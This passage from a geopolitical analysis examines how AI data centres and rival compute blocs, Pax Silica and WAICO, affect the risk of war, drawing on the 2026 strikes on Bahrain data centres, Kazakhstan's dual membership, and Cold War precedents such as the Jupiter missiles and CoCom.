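The law of neutrality gives states that host foreign servers only limited guidance. Under a Hague Convention of 1907, a neutral state may leave its telegraph and telephone lines open to belligerents if it treats both sides alike, but it must not let them set up military communication stations on its territory. A rented server used to pick bombing targets does more than a telephone line, and many lawyers think a belligerent may act against serious military use of neutral territory if the neutral state fails to stop it. But a government can hardly stop a use it doesn't know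 about, and Jarnecki and Sylvia of RUSI point out that most states lack a detailed picture of which of their critical services depend on which foreign-run data centres, let alone of what other countries run there.

### Outages and cut cables

People in other countries can also lose services that depend on the damaged site. TeleGeography writes of "widespread regional and global disruptions" in March, but the reported cases fit Chan's finding that the effects stayed local. Laws that keep data inside a country may have helped contain the outage. Customers under such laws couldn't move their data abroad, so their outages lasted longer, but they didn't compete for capacity elsewhere.

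An AI campus in one state would also have users in others. OpenAI has said that its Abu Dhabi cluster could serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes the Gulf as a hub for distributing American AI to the Middle East and Africa, and the Emirates have committed $1 billion to AI infrastructure and services in Africa. If African ministries come to depend on Abu Dhabi, a strike there would interrupt their work. Their governments would then have a grievance against the attacker, but few could respond militarily, and they might be more likely to press both sides to stop.

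Undersea cables reach even more countries. CSIS notes that cuts to four Red Sea cables in 2024 disrupted about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. The Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, denied cutting the cables but may have done so by accident. That February, a Houthi missile hit the cargo ship *Rubymar*, whose crew abandoned it at anchor. The ship drifted for days before it sank, and American officials thought its dragging anchor had probably cut the cables. Repairs took months, partly because Yemen's rival authorities disputed who could permit them.

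The Houthis threatened the same waters again in July 2026, when they declared a blockade of Saudi ports. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 22, 2026* (2026) reports that 30 commercial ships passed through the Bab el-Mandeb strait in about a day, down from 64 the day before. Even without cutting cables, a blockade keeps repair ships away and makes another drifting wreck more likely. The war had already delayed Meta's 2Africa cable project, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS Bahrain suffers major disruption due to the ongoing US-Iran conflict*.

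Cable cuts seem more likely to cause naval confrontations than to bring new countries into a war. Operators can usually reroute traffic, and a text exchange with an AI model takes only a few kilobytes, so it still works over a slower route. Responsibility is also hard to prove. Finland seized a tanker in December 2024 after cuts to a power cable and several data cables in the Baltic. NATO warships began patrolling there weeks later, although nobody had shown that Russia had ordered the damage.

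### When a government answers for its companies

An attack on an American company abroad puts pressure on Washington to respond, but doesn't oblige it to. In October 1987, for example, Iranian missiles hit two tankers off Kuwait a day apart. The first, the *Sungari*, had American owners and a Liberian flag, and the United States did not retaliate. The second, the *Sea Isle City*, was a Kuwaiti tanker that Washington had put under the American flag so that the US Navy could protect it. Three days later, American warships destroyed two Iranian oil platforms.

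The flag evidently mattered more than the owner. A data centre in Abu Dhabi has no flag, so an Amazon building there is more like the *Sungari*, which was American-owned but didn't fly the US flag. Washington would find an attack on Amazon harder to ignore than one on a tanker company, because of Amazon's size and its work for the Pentagon, but it could still choose not to respond.

CSIS describes Emirati and Saudi proposals for "digital embassies", in which foreign governments and firms would keep data in the Gulf under their own national laws. If ten governments kept their records in one building, a single drone could damage the property of all ten. Some of them might treat that as an attack on the state, and the prospect of that reaction might deter an attacker, but neither possibility has been tested.

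If the supplier does respond, the war can spread through the bases it uses. If an enemy hits a company's building in one host and the supplier launches its reply from a second, the enemy may then strike the second host. Jordan was exposed in this way in July 2026, when Iran attacked bases there that American forces used, killing three American soldiers at one of them on 17 July. That fighting began over shipping, but a reply to a data-centre strike could expose Jordan just as easily.

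### The strikes on Bahrain in July 2026

Iran and the United States agreed to a ceasefire in mid-June. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026) reports that the ceasefire collapsed after Iran allegedly attacked three ships near the Strait of Hormuz on 7 July. By 21 July the United States had bombed Iran eleven nights in a row.

That day the Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. They called it retaliation for American strikes the day before on the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, which is still under construction (Iran International, *IRGC says it struck Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, 2026). The Russian state outlet Vesti dates the American strikes a little earlier, to the night of 18–19 July (Кашеварова, *КСИР в ответ на атаки США ударил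 по центру данных Amazon*, 2026).

Iran seems to have hit two sites, one in Askar that belongs to the state-run telecoms company Batelco and an Amazon data centre in Zallaq. The conflict monitor ACLED, as cited in 中财网's *卫星图像显示亚马逊巴林数据中心遭伊朗导弹重创* (2026), dates the attacks on Askar to 18 and 21 July and those on Zallaq to 22 and 24 July. Iranian media published detailed satellite photographs of the damage. Bloomberg News compared them with independent European images and found damage at both sites, but the European images were too coarse to show how much, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*.

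If those dates are right, the first attack on Askar came before the strikes on Darkhovin. The Guards gave a different reason on 18 July, claiming that the American military used the centre. The Institute for the Study of War could not confirm this, or even that the building held Amazon servers (*Iran Update Special Report, July 24, 2026*, 2026). The strikes on Darkhovin may explain why Iran fired again on 21 July, but they can't explain why it first chose the site.

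Amazon declined to comment to Bloomberg. When L'Orient Today published *Iran military says attacked US bases in Jordan, Kuwait, and Bahrain* (2026), neither Amazon nor the Bahraini authorities had responded to the Guards' claim of another strike on 24 July. Bahrain's military said that day only that it had intercepted several attacks on unnamed civilian targets.

The missiles probably interrupted very little. Tom's Hardware saw no effect on Amazon's services, as the company's Bahrain region had been offline since the spring. W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found that the latest entry on Amazon's status page dated from 30 April. The strikes may still have made repair impossible. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that in September Amazon said the damage in Bahrain covered several zones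 and exceeded what its services could withstand. However, some of that damage came from the spring attacks.

Iran was firing cruise missiles at data centres that hardly anyone was using. The Institute for the Study of War thinks Iran attacked civilian sites in Bahrain to make hosting American forces more damaging and to get Bahrain to press Washington to stop bombing. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Bahrain and Kuwait struck Iran that month, with targeting intelligence and air cover from the Emirates.

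Washington does not seem to have treated the data-centre strikes as a separate provocation. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 30, 2026* (2026), Washington described its strikes of 29 July as a response to attacks on American forces the day before. More states became involved that month, but over other disputes. The Houthi blockade, for example, followed a Saudi strike on the airport in Yemen's capital to stop an Iranian flight from landing. The Emirati help for Bahrain and Kuwait is the closest case of one host joining in because of attacks on another, but the Emirates had their own reasons, since Iran had hit them hardest that spring.

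### The Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey

Turkey became part of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, about 10,000 kilometres away, because it hosted American missiles. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, European governments saw that Soviet rockets would soon reach American cities, and they doubted that the United States would still risk a nuclear war for them. President Eisenhower offered NATO allies nuclear missiles as reassurance. Italy accepted 30 Jupiters and Turkey 15. The host countries' crews operated the missiles, but the United States kept control of the warheads.

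The Jupiter missiles stood in the open and needed fuelling before launch, so a Soviet attack could easily have destroyed them. They were useful for little except a first strike, which gave Moscow a strong reason to hit them early in any war. In 1961, President Kennedy's officials considered cancelling the deployment in Turkey. Turkey objected, and after Kennedy's difficult summit with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that June, the officials worried that cancelling would look weak.

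Khrushchev later gave the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey as one reason for sending his own missiles to Cuba. He also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion and to make up for a shortage of long-range missiles. When the Americans discovered the Cuban sites in October 1962, Kennedy's advisers expected that if they bombed Cuba, the Soviet Union might bomb the Jupiters in Turkey. They thought NATO would then have to respond, probably by attacking a Soviet base. This fear and a similar one about Berlin were among the reasons Kennedy began with a naval blockade. On 27 October his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, suggested disabling the Jupiters before any attack on Cuba, so that Moscow would have less reason to strike Turkey.

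That day Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. The Turkish government rejected any such trade. That evening Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiter missiles would be gone in four or five months if Moscow kept the arrangement secret. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw his missiles from Cuba. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali argue from Soviet records that he had decided to withdraw before he heard of the offer. If they are right, the trade mattered less than people once thought, though it helped him defend the retreat to his colleagues.

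The United States did not consult Turkey before promising the Soviet Union, during the Cuban missile crisis, that it would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. It told Turkey and Italy that the missiles were obsolete and that submarines would replace them, which was true but left out the promise. The last Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963, and the promise stayed officially secret for decades.

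The Jupiter missiles increased the danger to Turkey, but that danger also made Kennedy more cautious, and he gave up little by removing them. A supplier could trade away a compute tie in the same way. To settle a crisis with China or Iran, Washington could quietly promise to refuse chip licences or keep a planned campus small, and the host might be told only that the project was delayed. Giving up a working data centre would be harder because it would belong to a company making money from it, whereas the Jupiters were government property that Washington already wanted to replace. Moscow could also check that the missiles were gone, but Iran would have no way to confirm that a server had stopped doing military work.

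### Whether bombing machines keeps a war smaller

Data centres might also help limit a war. A government that feels it has to answer an attack could destroy a building that holds expensive machines and few people, instead of killing soldiers, hitting civilians or looking weak. Jarnecki and Sylvia think the March strikes served mostly as a message to supporters of American military power, which is at least consistent with this idea.

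American responses to two attacks support the idea that destroying a machine provokes a weaker response than killing a person. In June 2019 Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance aircraft worth well over $100 million. President Trump called off retaliatory air strikes, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate. That December a rocket attack in Iraq killed one American contractor. Within about a week, the United States had blamed an Iranian-backed militia and bombed it, militia supporters had attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, and Trump had ordered the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

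Data centres can keep a war smaller, though, only if attackers hit them instead of something worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in ten crises an attacker would bomb an American base in four and hold back in six. If each bombing has a 25 per cent chance of starting a wider war, the expected number of wider wars is one. Now suppose the attacker can also bomb data centres, with a 10 per cent chance of a wider war each time. It switches from a base to a data centre in two of the four crises, but it also bombs a data centre in three of the six where it would have held back. The expected number of wider wars is now 2 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.10, which is still one. It would be 0.7 if the attacker held back in all six, and 1.3 if it bombed a data centre in all six.

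The July strikes count against the hopeful view. On 24 July Iran claimed attacks on a data centre and an air base barracks in Bahrain. The Institute for the Study of War judged that Iran was trying to kill a steady number of Americans by attacking places where they slept and relaxed. The attacks on data centres added to those attacks rather than replacing them. But the two sides were already at war, and a government that has decided to kill soldiers has little reason to send a gentler signal. Iran's warning of 31 March, which told technology workers to stay away from their offices, fits the hopeful view better.

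Three kinds of evidence would help answer the question. Researchers could compare similar disputes to see whether attacks on bases are rarer where there are data centres to hit, or whether the total number of attacks is higher. They could also look at how suppliers respond to strikes that destroy machines but kill nobody, when the supplier had been at peace with the attacker. No such case exists yet for a data centre. The best evidence would be records of what the attacker's leaders discussed before choosing the target. Historians know that the Jupiter missiles influenced Kennedy's decisions during the Cuban crisis because he secretly taped many of his meetings. The full recordings were not public for more than thirty years.

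## How one bloc leads to a rival bloc

A compute bloc could make war between the United States and China more likely even if no one bombs a data centre. The supplier left out may build its own bloc, and both may then press unaligned states to choose a side.

### Exclusion and ultimatums

Suppose a supplier offers its best technology only to partners it trusts. Excluded governments worry about losing access to chips, models or markets, and a rival supplier brings some of them into its own bloc. The first supplier now fears that partners who belong to both blocs will leak its technology, so it tells them to choose one. The rival takes this as proof that the first bloc was hostile all along, and asks more of its own members.

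The political scientist Robert Jervis called this pattern the spiral model in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Two states that want only security can become enemies because each mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to do harm. Jervis contrasted this with the deterrence model, in which the rival does want to expand and sees restraint as weakness. A stricter American bloc makes matters worse if Beijing mainly fears exclusion, but a looser one would not calm Beijing if it mainly wants to displace the United States.

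The Cold War alliances show how hard it is to tell whether a rival bloc is a reaction to the first or was already planned. In March 1954 the Soviet Union suggested that it might join NATO, and the Western powers refused. West Germany joined in May 1955, and within days the Soviet Union and seven allies signed the Warsaw Pact. The pact mostly formalised control that Moscow already had, since it had troops in several of those countries and treaties with most of them, but the timing makes it look like a reaction to NATO's expansion.

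An ultimatum can also drive away some of the supplier's partners. Suppose ten states deal with both the American and Chinese suppliers, and six gain more from the Americans and four from the Chinese. If Washington makes them choose and they all follow their interests, it keeps six partners and loses four. Washington might accept that if the ten were leaking valuable technology. But the number of states with a stake in good relations between the two suppliers falls from ten to none.

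### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body based in the city. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. By mid-August it had 38 members, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.

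China proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states. Washington launched Pax Silica more than four months later, so the dates don't fit the account in Voronoi's *The AI Cold War* (2026), which presents WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica. President Trump's order promoting exports of American AI is also an unlikely cause, because he signed it only three days before the Chinese proposal and governments rarely design an international organisation that quickly. The American controls on chip sales to China, which date from October 2022, are a more likely grievance.

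The Chinese government presents its organisation as a remedy for exclusion. President Xi Jinping called it China's answer on behalf of the Global South, according to IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026). In November the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily accused the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration of building "an exclusive small circle" (*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, 2026). Such complaints are useful as propaganda even if Chinese leaders don't feel threatened, so they are weak evidence of fear.

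The two groups offer different things and bind their members in different ways:

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 25 signatories, of which seven founders and three later partners signed the stricter San Francisco Declaration | 38 founding members |
| Legal form | Declarations with no legal force | A treaty that each member has to approve at home |
| What members get | Access to shared investment projects, with chips still subject to separate American licences | Promises of 5,000 training places for developing countries, regional centres for applying AI, and an AI weather system for 30 countries |
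| What members are meant to do | Work on joint projects and export controls | Align technical standards, make systems work together and support open-source AI |
| Progress by December 2026 | Five proposed working groups and a proposed fund | China has ratified, but the organisation is not yet fully operational |

WAICO has the stronger legal form, but its members have taken on few burdens. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of the 38 to approve it. None of the functions RCC lists would require a member to give up American chips.

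Pax Silica's texts, by contrast, are not binding, and the November declaration brought no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). But the American government decides who may buy the best chips, so a member that displeases Washington could lose a data centre's worth of processors. A WAICO member that displeases Beijing might lose some training places.

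The two groups had 62 members between them in the autumn, counting the EU as one and Kazakhstan once. Even if every EU country counted separately, more than half of the world's states would belong to neither. Voronoi lists Vietnam and Saudi Arabia among those that have stayed out.

### The draft letter and Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica Declaration and the looser AI Opportunity statement in Washington on 25 June, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). Three weeks later it signed the WAICO agreement. On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement. Kazakhstan's double membership had caused alarm in Washington, according to the Reuters report, which the Jerusalem Post carried as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*.

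The Pax Silica drafters described a signature as a commitment that a country could not combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". They wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". They did not name China, but an American official quoted in Stanciuc's *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (2026) doubted that a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining an initiative that China had designed to promote a competing vision.

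There is no public evidence that Washington ever sent the letter. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not find out when the department meant to send it or whether officials would change it. A week later the department had still not publicly adopted the draft's position, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). In mid-September RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* described Washington as "signaling" that Kazakhstan might have to choose, which suggests that Washington had not yet formally told it to do so. Kazakhstan still belonged to both groups on 22 October, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, and Kemelova's *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026) treated both partnerships as current on 9 November. Washington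 may have warned Kazakhstan privately, but if so, Kazakhstan did not comply.

The State Department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". China's embassy in Washington said it opposed politicising trade and technology. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan both criticised the idea, according to IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). Uzbekistan had joined only WAICO, so an exclusive rule would have shut it out even though it wanted more cooperation with the United States. No partner is known to have left WAICO because of the draft.

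Kazakhstan had reasons to join both blocs. Its national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips, and it had to wait for an American export licence before starting the first one, RUSI reports. Its AI minister plans a site at Ekibastuz with 100,000 AI chips, nearly three times as many as Washington allowed either G42 or Humain to buy in November 2025. Its two main Kazakh-language models build on weights that the American company Meta published. China supplies parts of several other layers of Kazakhstan's AI stack. In *From Balancing to Active Hedging*, the historian Fatima Kukeyeva argues that Kazakhstan has deliberately reduced its exposure to any one power since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

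Kazakhstan also has something to bargain with. It mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 per cent of the uranium delivered to American reactor operators, more than any country except Canada, according to The Times of Central Asia. A Kazakh producer also plans to build a plant for gallium, a chip material whose supply China dominates. Expelling Kazakhstan would weaken Washington's effort to depend less on Chinese minerals. That may be why the letter stayed in draft, though nobody in the department has said so.

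Washington may have found a way around the problem by forming an inner group of the ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, none of which belongs to WAICO. If the deeper cooperation happens there, Kazakhstan can stay in the outer circle and nobody has to expel it. This is a guess, since the State Department may have just started with the partners who were ready. Shkurti Özdemir (2026), in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, expects most states to avoid choosing one side and to manage their dependencies layer by layer. But states that hedge may find China a less reliable fallback than they hoped, because Beijing was also considering limits on foreign access to its leading models, according to the Reuters report.

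### When states in between have to choose

Ukraine is the most worrying precedent. In 2013 the EU was offering it a deep free-trade agreement, while Russia wanted it in a customs union. José Manuel Barroso, then president of the European Commission, said a country could not have both. Russia held up Ukrainian goods at the border that summer, and in November President Viktor Yanukovych put off signing the EU agreement. Mass protests followed, he fled in February 2014, and Russia seized Crimea.

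The demand that Ukraine choose between the EU and Russia turned a manageable disagreement inside the country into an emergency, though Russia chose to invade and had wanted to control Ukraine long before the trade dispute. The EU had a technical reason for the demand, because members of a customs union give up the right to set their own tariffs. No such rule stops Kazakhstan from running Nvidia chips and attending meetings in Shanghai. Kazakhstan is also in less danger than Ukraine was, as long as neither supplier is ready to use force to keep it in its bloc, and China has not threatened to do so.

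Finland shows that a state can stay between two blocs for decades. It had a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union from 1948, and in 1973 it signed a cooperation agreement with Comecon, the Soviet-led economic organisation, and a free-trade agreement with the European Economic Community. In 1975 it hosted the Helsinki summit, where 35 states from both camps accepted Europe's borders. The drawback was that Moscow interfered in Finnish politics throughout. Still, Finland's leaders could invite both sides because they had not fallen out with either. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, has similar ambitions and has offered to host WAICO's first meeting. The Belfer Center's *Kazakhstan* describes the country as a would-be "connector" between the powers.

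### What polarization has done to the frequency of war

Political scientists call a system of states polarized when its members divide into separate camps with few ties between them. J. David Singer and Melvin Small published the first large statistical study of how alliances relate to war in 1968. For each year from 1815 to 1945, they measured how many states belonged to alliances and how nearly the major powers' alliances formed two opposing blocs. They compared these figures with the length and military death toll of the wars that began over the next few years.

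More alliances and more polarization were associated with less war in the nineteenth century but more war in the twentieth. When Singer and Small combined the two periods, the patterns largely cancelled out. The twentieth-century result rests on very little evidence, because the two world wars account for most of the fighting between 1900 and 1945.

Michael Wallace (1973) extended the period to 1964 and tested for a curved relationship between polarization and war instead of a linear one. He found the most war when polarization was either very low or very high, and the least when it was moderate. That could explain why Singer and Small got different results for different centuries. When polarization is low, states without reliable allies are tempting to attack. When it is high, two rigid camps can turn any local quarrel into a general war. If Wallace is right, the effect of a new bloc depends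 on how divided the world already is.

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (1978) separated the number of blocs from their tightness. He compared every pair of states by how similar their lists of allies were, grouped the similar ones together, and called a group tight when its members had nearly the same allies. He found that the risk of war had little relation to how tight the blocs were and more to changes in their tightness. In the twentieth century, wars tended to begin after the blocs had been tightening, and those wars also lasted longer. He found no comparable pattern for the nineteenth century.

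By that measure, a demand that partners leave WAICO would matter more than the existence of two groups, because the members of each group would then have more similar ties. But leaders who expect a war also tighten their alliances, as Britain did with Poland in August 1939. There have been too few major wars to tell whether tighter alliances help cause war or are only a sign that leaders expect it.

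Later evidence is mixed. Zeev Maoz (2006) applied measures from network analysis to the years up to 2002 and also found that greater polarization went with more conflict. But between 1949 and 1989, Europe was about as polarized as it has ever been, and its two camps never fought each other. Nuclear weapons may explain this peace, which would make the pre-1945 results a poor guide to the United States and China.

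These studies suggest that the effect of a compute bloc depends on which states join. Japan and Australia were American allies for seventy years before Pax Silica, so their membership hardly changes existing alignments. Kazakhstan, the Emirates and India had stronger ties to both sides. If compute deals pull such states into one camp, they cut ties to the other camp that the older alliances had left in place.

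### Trade blocs and ties across the divide

A compute bloc resembles a trade bloc at least as much as an alliance. Preferential trade agreements give members lower tariffs than outsiders get. Edward Mansfield and Jon Pevehouse (2000) studied pairs of states from 1950 to 1985 and found that members of the same agreement were less likely to have a militarized dispute with each other, especially if they traded a lot. Trade had little effect on disputes between states that shared no agreement.

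Mansfield and Pevehouse argue that an agreement makes future trade more certain, so a dispute puts more at risk, and that it gives governments a place to bargain. As with defence pacts, part of the result may arise because friendly states are more likely to sign agreements, although they controlled for alliances and other signs of friendship.

Mansfield and Pevehouse's finding is about peace among members of a trade bloc, and they did not find that trade blocs keep the peace with outsiders. Israel bombed Qatar in September 2025, and fourteen months later both signed the San Francisco Declaration. If shared membership calms disputes, the effect should be easiest to notice between these two countries. It would probably be weaker than in a trade agreement, because the declaration guarantees nothing, while members of a trade agreement lose guaranteed tariff rates if they fall out.

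Many scholars think ties between blocs restrain war. The anthropologist Max Gluckman made the argument in 1955 about the Nuer, a people in what is now South Sudan. Nuer men married women from other groups, so a blood feud set a man against his own in-laws, who had reason to press for a settlement. Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer (1964) applied similar reasoning to states. A government has reason to limit each quarrel when its opponent on one question is its partner on another, and it has less attention to spare for any single rival.

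Europe in 1914 is the standard objection to the claim that ties between states prevent war. Britain and Germany were major customers of each other, London insurers covered German merchant ships, and the two monarchs were cousins, yet the countries still went to war. Some ties may even have encouraged Germany's leaders to risk war, because they hoped Britain would stay neutral. Kenneth Waltz argued more broadly that close contact gives states more to quarrel about. American and Chinese dependence on each other's chips and minerals partly supports him, since it gave both governments the means to fight over trade in 2025, though it also gave them reasons to stop.

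Italy's behaviour in 1914 is more favourable to the claim. It belonged to the Triple Alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary, but in 1902 it had secretly promised France to stay neutral if Germany attacked. Italy stayed out when war came, then joined the other side in 1915 in return for promises of territory. Its double commitment delayed its own entry by nine months but did not prevent the war, and it made Italy an unreliable partner to everyone. Cases like this give some basis to Washington's fear that Kazakhstan would be a poor guardian of American technology.

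Ties held by middle-sized states probably restrain the great powers only a little. Mansfield and Pevehouse's results suggest that ties restrain conflict better when states share rules, and Kazakhstan's double membership gives the United States and China no shared rules. Direct arrangements between those two countries would matter more than any number of states with ties to both.

### CoCom and the limits of a Western embargo

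The closest Cold War parallel to Pax Silica is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Western governments set it up in Paris in late 1949 to agree on which goods their companies could not sell to communist states. Most NATO members and Japan eventually belonged. Members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and dual-use goods such as advanced computers, and any member could block another's request for an exception. CoCom had no founding treaty, and each government enforced the lists under its own law.

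The US Congress wanted something firmer, so it passed the Battle Act of 1951, under which countries that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc could lose American aid. Presidents mostly used the exceptions the law allowed, because cutting off Britain or France would have hurt the Western alliance more than the shipments did. Britain successfully pushed for shorter embargo lists in 1954, and in 1957 it dropped the extra restrictions on trade with China despite American objections. CoCom survived the 1982 quarrel over the Siberian gas pipeline and lasted until 1994, partly because Washington tolerated a good deal of disobedience.

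The CoCom embargo kept the Soviet Union from depending on Western computers, which protected the West's military lead but also denied it a source of leverage. Moscow responded by copying and stealing Western technology. In the early 1980s a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, gave French intelligence thousands of documents that described a huge programme for acquiring it. The embargo was only one cause of this separation. The Soviet Union had preferred self-sufficiency since the 1920s, and it founded Comecon in January 1949, before CoCom existed.

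It is unclear whether CoCom changed the risk of war. The Korean War began within months of its founding, but the Soviet records of Stalin's decision to back the invasion deal with American troops and resolve, not trade. CoCom may have helped deter war by keeping Western forces ahead. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controls for making quieter submarine propellers, which alarmed the US Navy. But Soviet submarines were also getting quieter for other reasons.

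CoCom's treatment of neutral countries offers Washington an alternative to the August draft. In the 1980s the United States pressed Austria, Sweden and Finland to stop sensitive Western goods from passing through to the East. All three tightened their export rules without joining CoCom or ending their trade with Moscow. A similar approach to Kazakhstan would mean inspecting its data centres for diverted chips while leaving it free to attend meetings in Shanghai.

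### The Soviet copy of System/360

The Soviet bloc also tried to build a technology stack of its own. In 1964 the American company IBM announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that ran the same programs. Soviet officials decided in the late 1960s to copy it, and in 1969 several Comecon members agreed to share the work on what they called the Unified System. The Soviet Union, East Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary built processors, while Bulgaria specialised in disk drives and other storage equipment. The first machines appeared in the early 1970s.

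Copying let the bloc use the huge stock of software written for IBM machines. Sergei Lebedev, the designer of the best Soviet computers, opposed the decision. It made the bloc's governments less dependent on American machines but left them dependent on American ideas. IBM began selling the successor, System/370, before the Unified System's first machines were ready, so the bloc's engineers spent the next two decades following a design that an American company kept changing.

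The programme tied the allies together less than Moscow hoped. Bulgaria gained a large export industry from the programme and so had a reason to support it. But Hungary's small machine was based on a French design and could not run the same programs as the larger models. Poland kept building Odra computers that could run software from the British company ICL. Members that could get Western equipment often preferred it.

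The Unified System does not seem to have alarmed Washington or affected the risk of war. Its machines mostly did accounting, planning and science, while the Soviet armed forces had separate computers for missile defence and other urgent tasks. A rival bloc that is several years behind also gives the leading supplier little reason to panic. The comparison with China is imperfect because Chinese models with downloadable weights have been closing the gap with American ones. The newest models can also find and exploit software flaws, so a Chinese AI stack could worry Washington in a way that Comecon's computers did not.

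### Whether clear camps prevent miscalculation

Defenders of exclusive blocs can answer that ambiguity starts wars. In *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964), Waltz argued that two dominant powers make fewer mistakes because they watch each other closely and have nobody else to blame. Cold War Europe is the best evidence. When Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956 and the Czechoslovak reform movement in 1968, NATO did not intervene, because everybody knew those countries were on the Soviet side of the line. The most dangerous European crises were over Berlin, where the line was in dispute.

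The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A Constructed Peace* (1999) that Europe became stable only around 1963. By then the Soviet Union had in practice accepted the Western position in Berlin, American troops were staying, and West Germany was not going to have nuclear weapons. On this account, the two camps had existed for more than a decade before the peace became stable, and it did so because each side accepted what the other held. A draft letter telling 35 governments to choose might make the camps clearer, but it would not bring Washington and Beijing closer to accepting each other's position.

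While the lines between the Cold War blocs were clear in Europe, the superpowers backed opposite sides in wars in Korea, Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan, where millions of people died. If stable blocs move competition to the states between them, Japan and Germany would become safer, but Kazakhstan or Vietnam would face more risk.

The European line was also easy to see. It ran along fences and minefields, with armies on both sides and a treaty that promised a response if anyone crossed it. The line between compute blocs runs through individual countries, where a ministry may use an American model in one office and a Chinese one in the next. Because membership carries no promise of defence, an attacker cannot tell from it who would fight.

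A published list of members can mislead rivals about which countries a bloc will defend. In January 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described a defensive perimeter in the Pacific that left out South Korea and Taiwan. North Korea invaded the South five months later, and the United States went to war to defend it. Historians disagree about how much the speech influenced Stalin, but it did not help him predict the American response. Taiwan is also missing from the list of Pax Silica's signatories.

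## Whether a bloc's lead gives rivals a reason to act early

A compute bloc's success could also lead to war. If the American-led group pulls far ahead in AI, China will have to choose between living with a weaker position and acting while its chances are still good. Supporters of a strong bloc expect the lead to make war less likely, because rivals would see that fighting was pointless.

### The argument for peace through a lead

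Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known version of this argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which called for an "entente" of democracies. In the extracts that the writer Richard North (2025) discusses, the coalition uses AI to gain military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick, and offers more and more countries a share of AI's benefits, the carrot, in return for their support.

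Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of 1953 that shared civilian nuclear technology. North considers that programme a disappointment. It did lead to international inspections of nuclear plants, but the superpowers' arsenals kept growing, and India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposes a coalition that would share chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and deny them to adversaries. Members would also defend each other against hostile AI, a commitment that appears in none of the Pax Silica texts. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Ideally, he writes, the whole world would eventually join the coalition.

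At a closed lunch during the G7 summit in France on 17 June, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Amodei wanted the coalition to include a chip trade that excludes China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead, but nobody made a commitment. Five days earlier, the US Commerce Department had ordered Amodei's company, Anthropic, to cut off foreign users. President Emmanuel Macron of France said the order had "clarified the stakes", because one government could "turn off the switch", as Nusca (2026) reports in *AI chiefs call for regulation collaboration at the G7 summit*. Nusca adds that the AI companies want stable rules while they sell their products to these governments.

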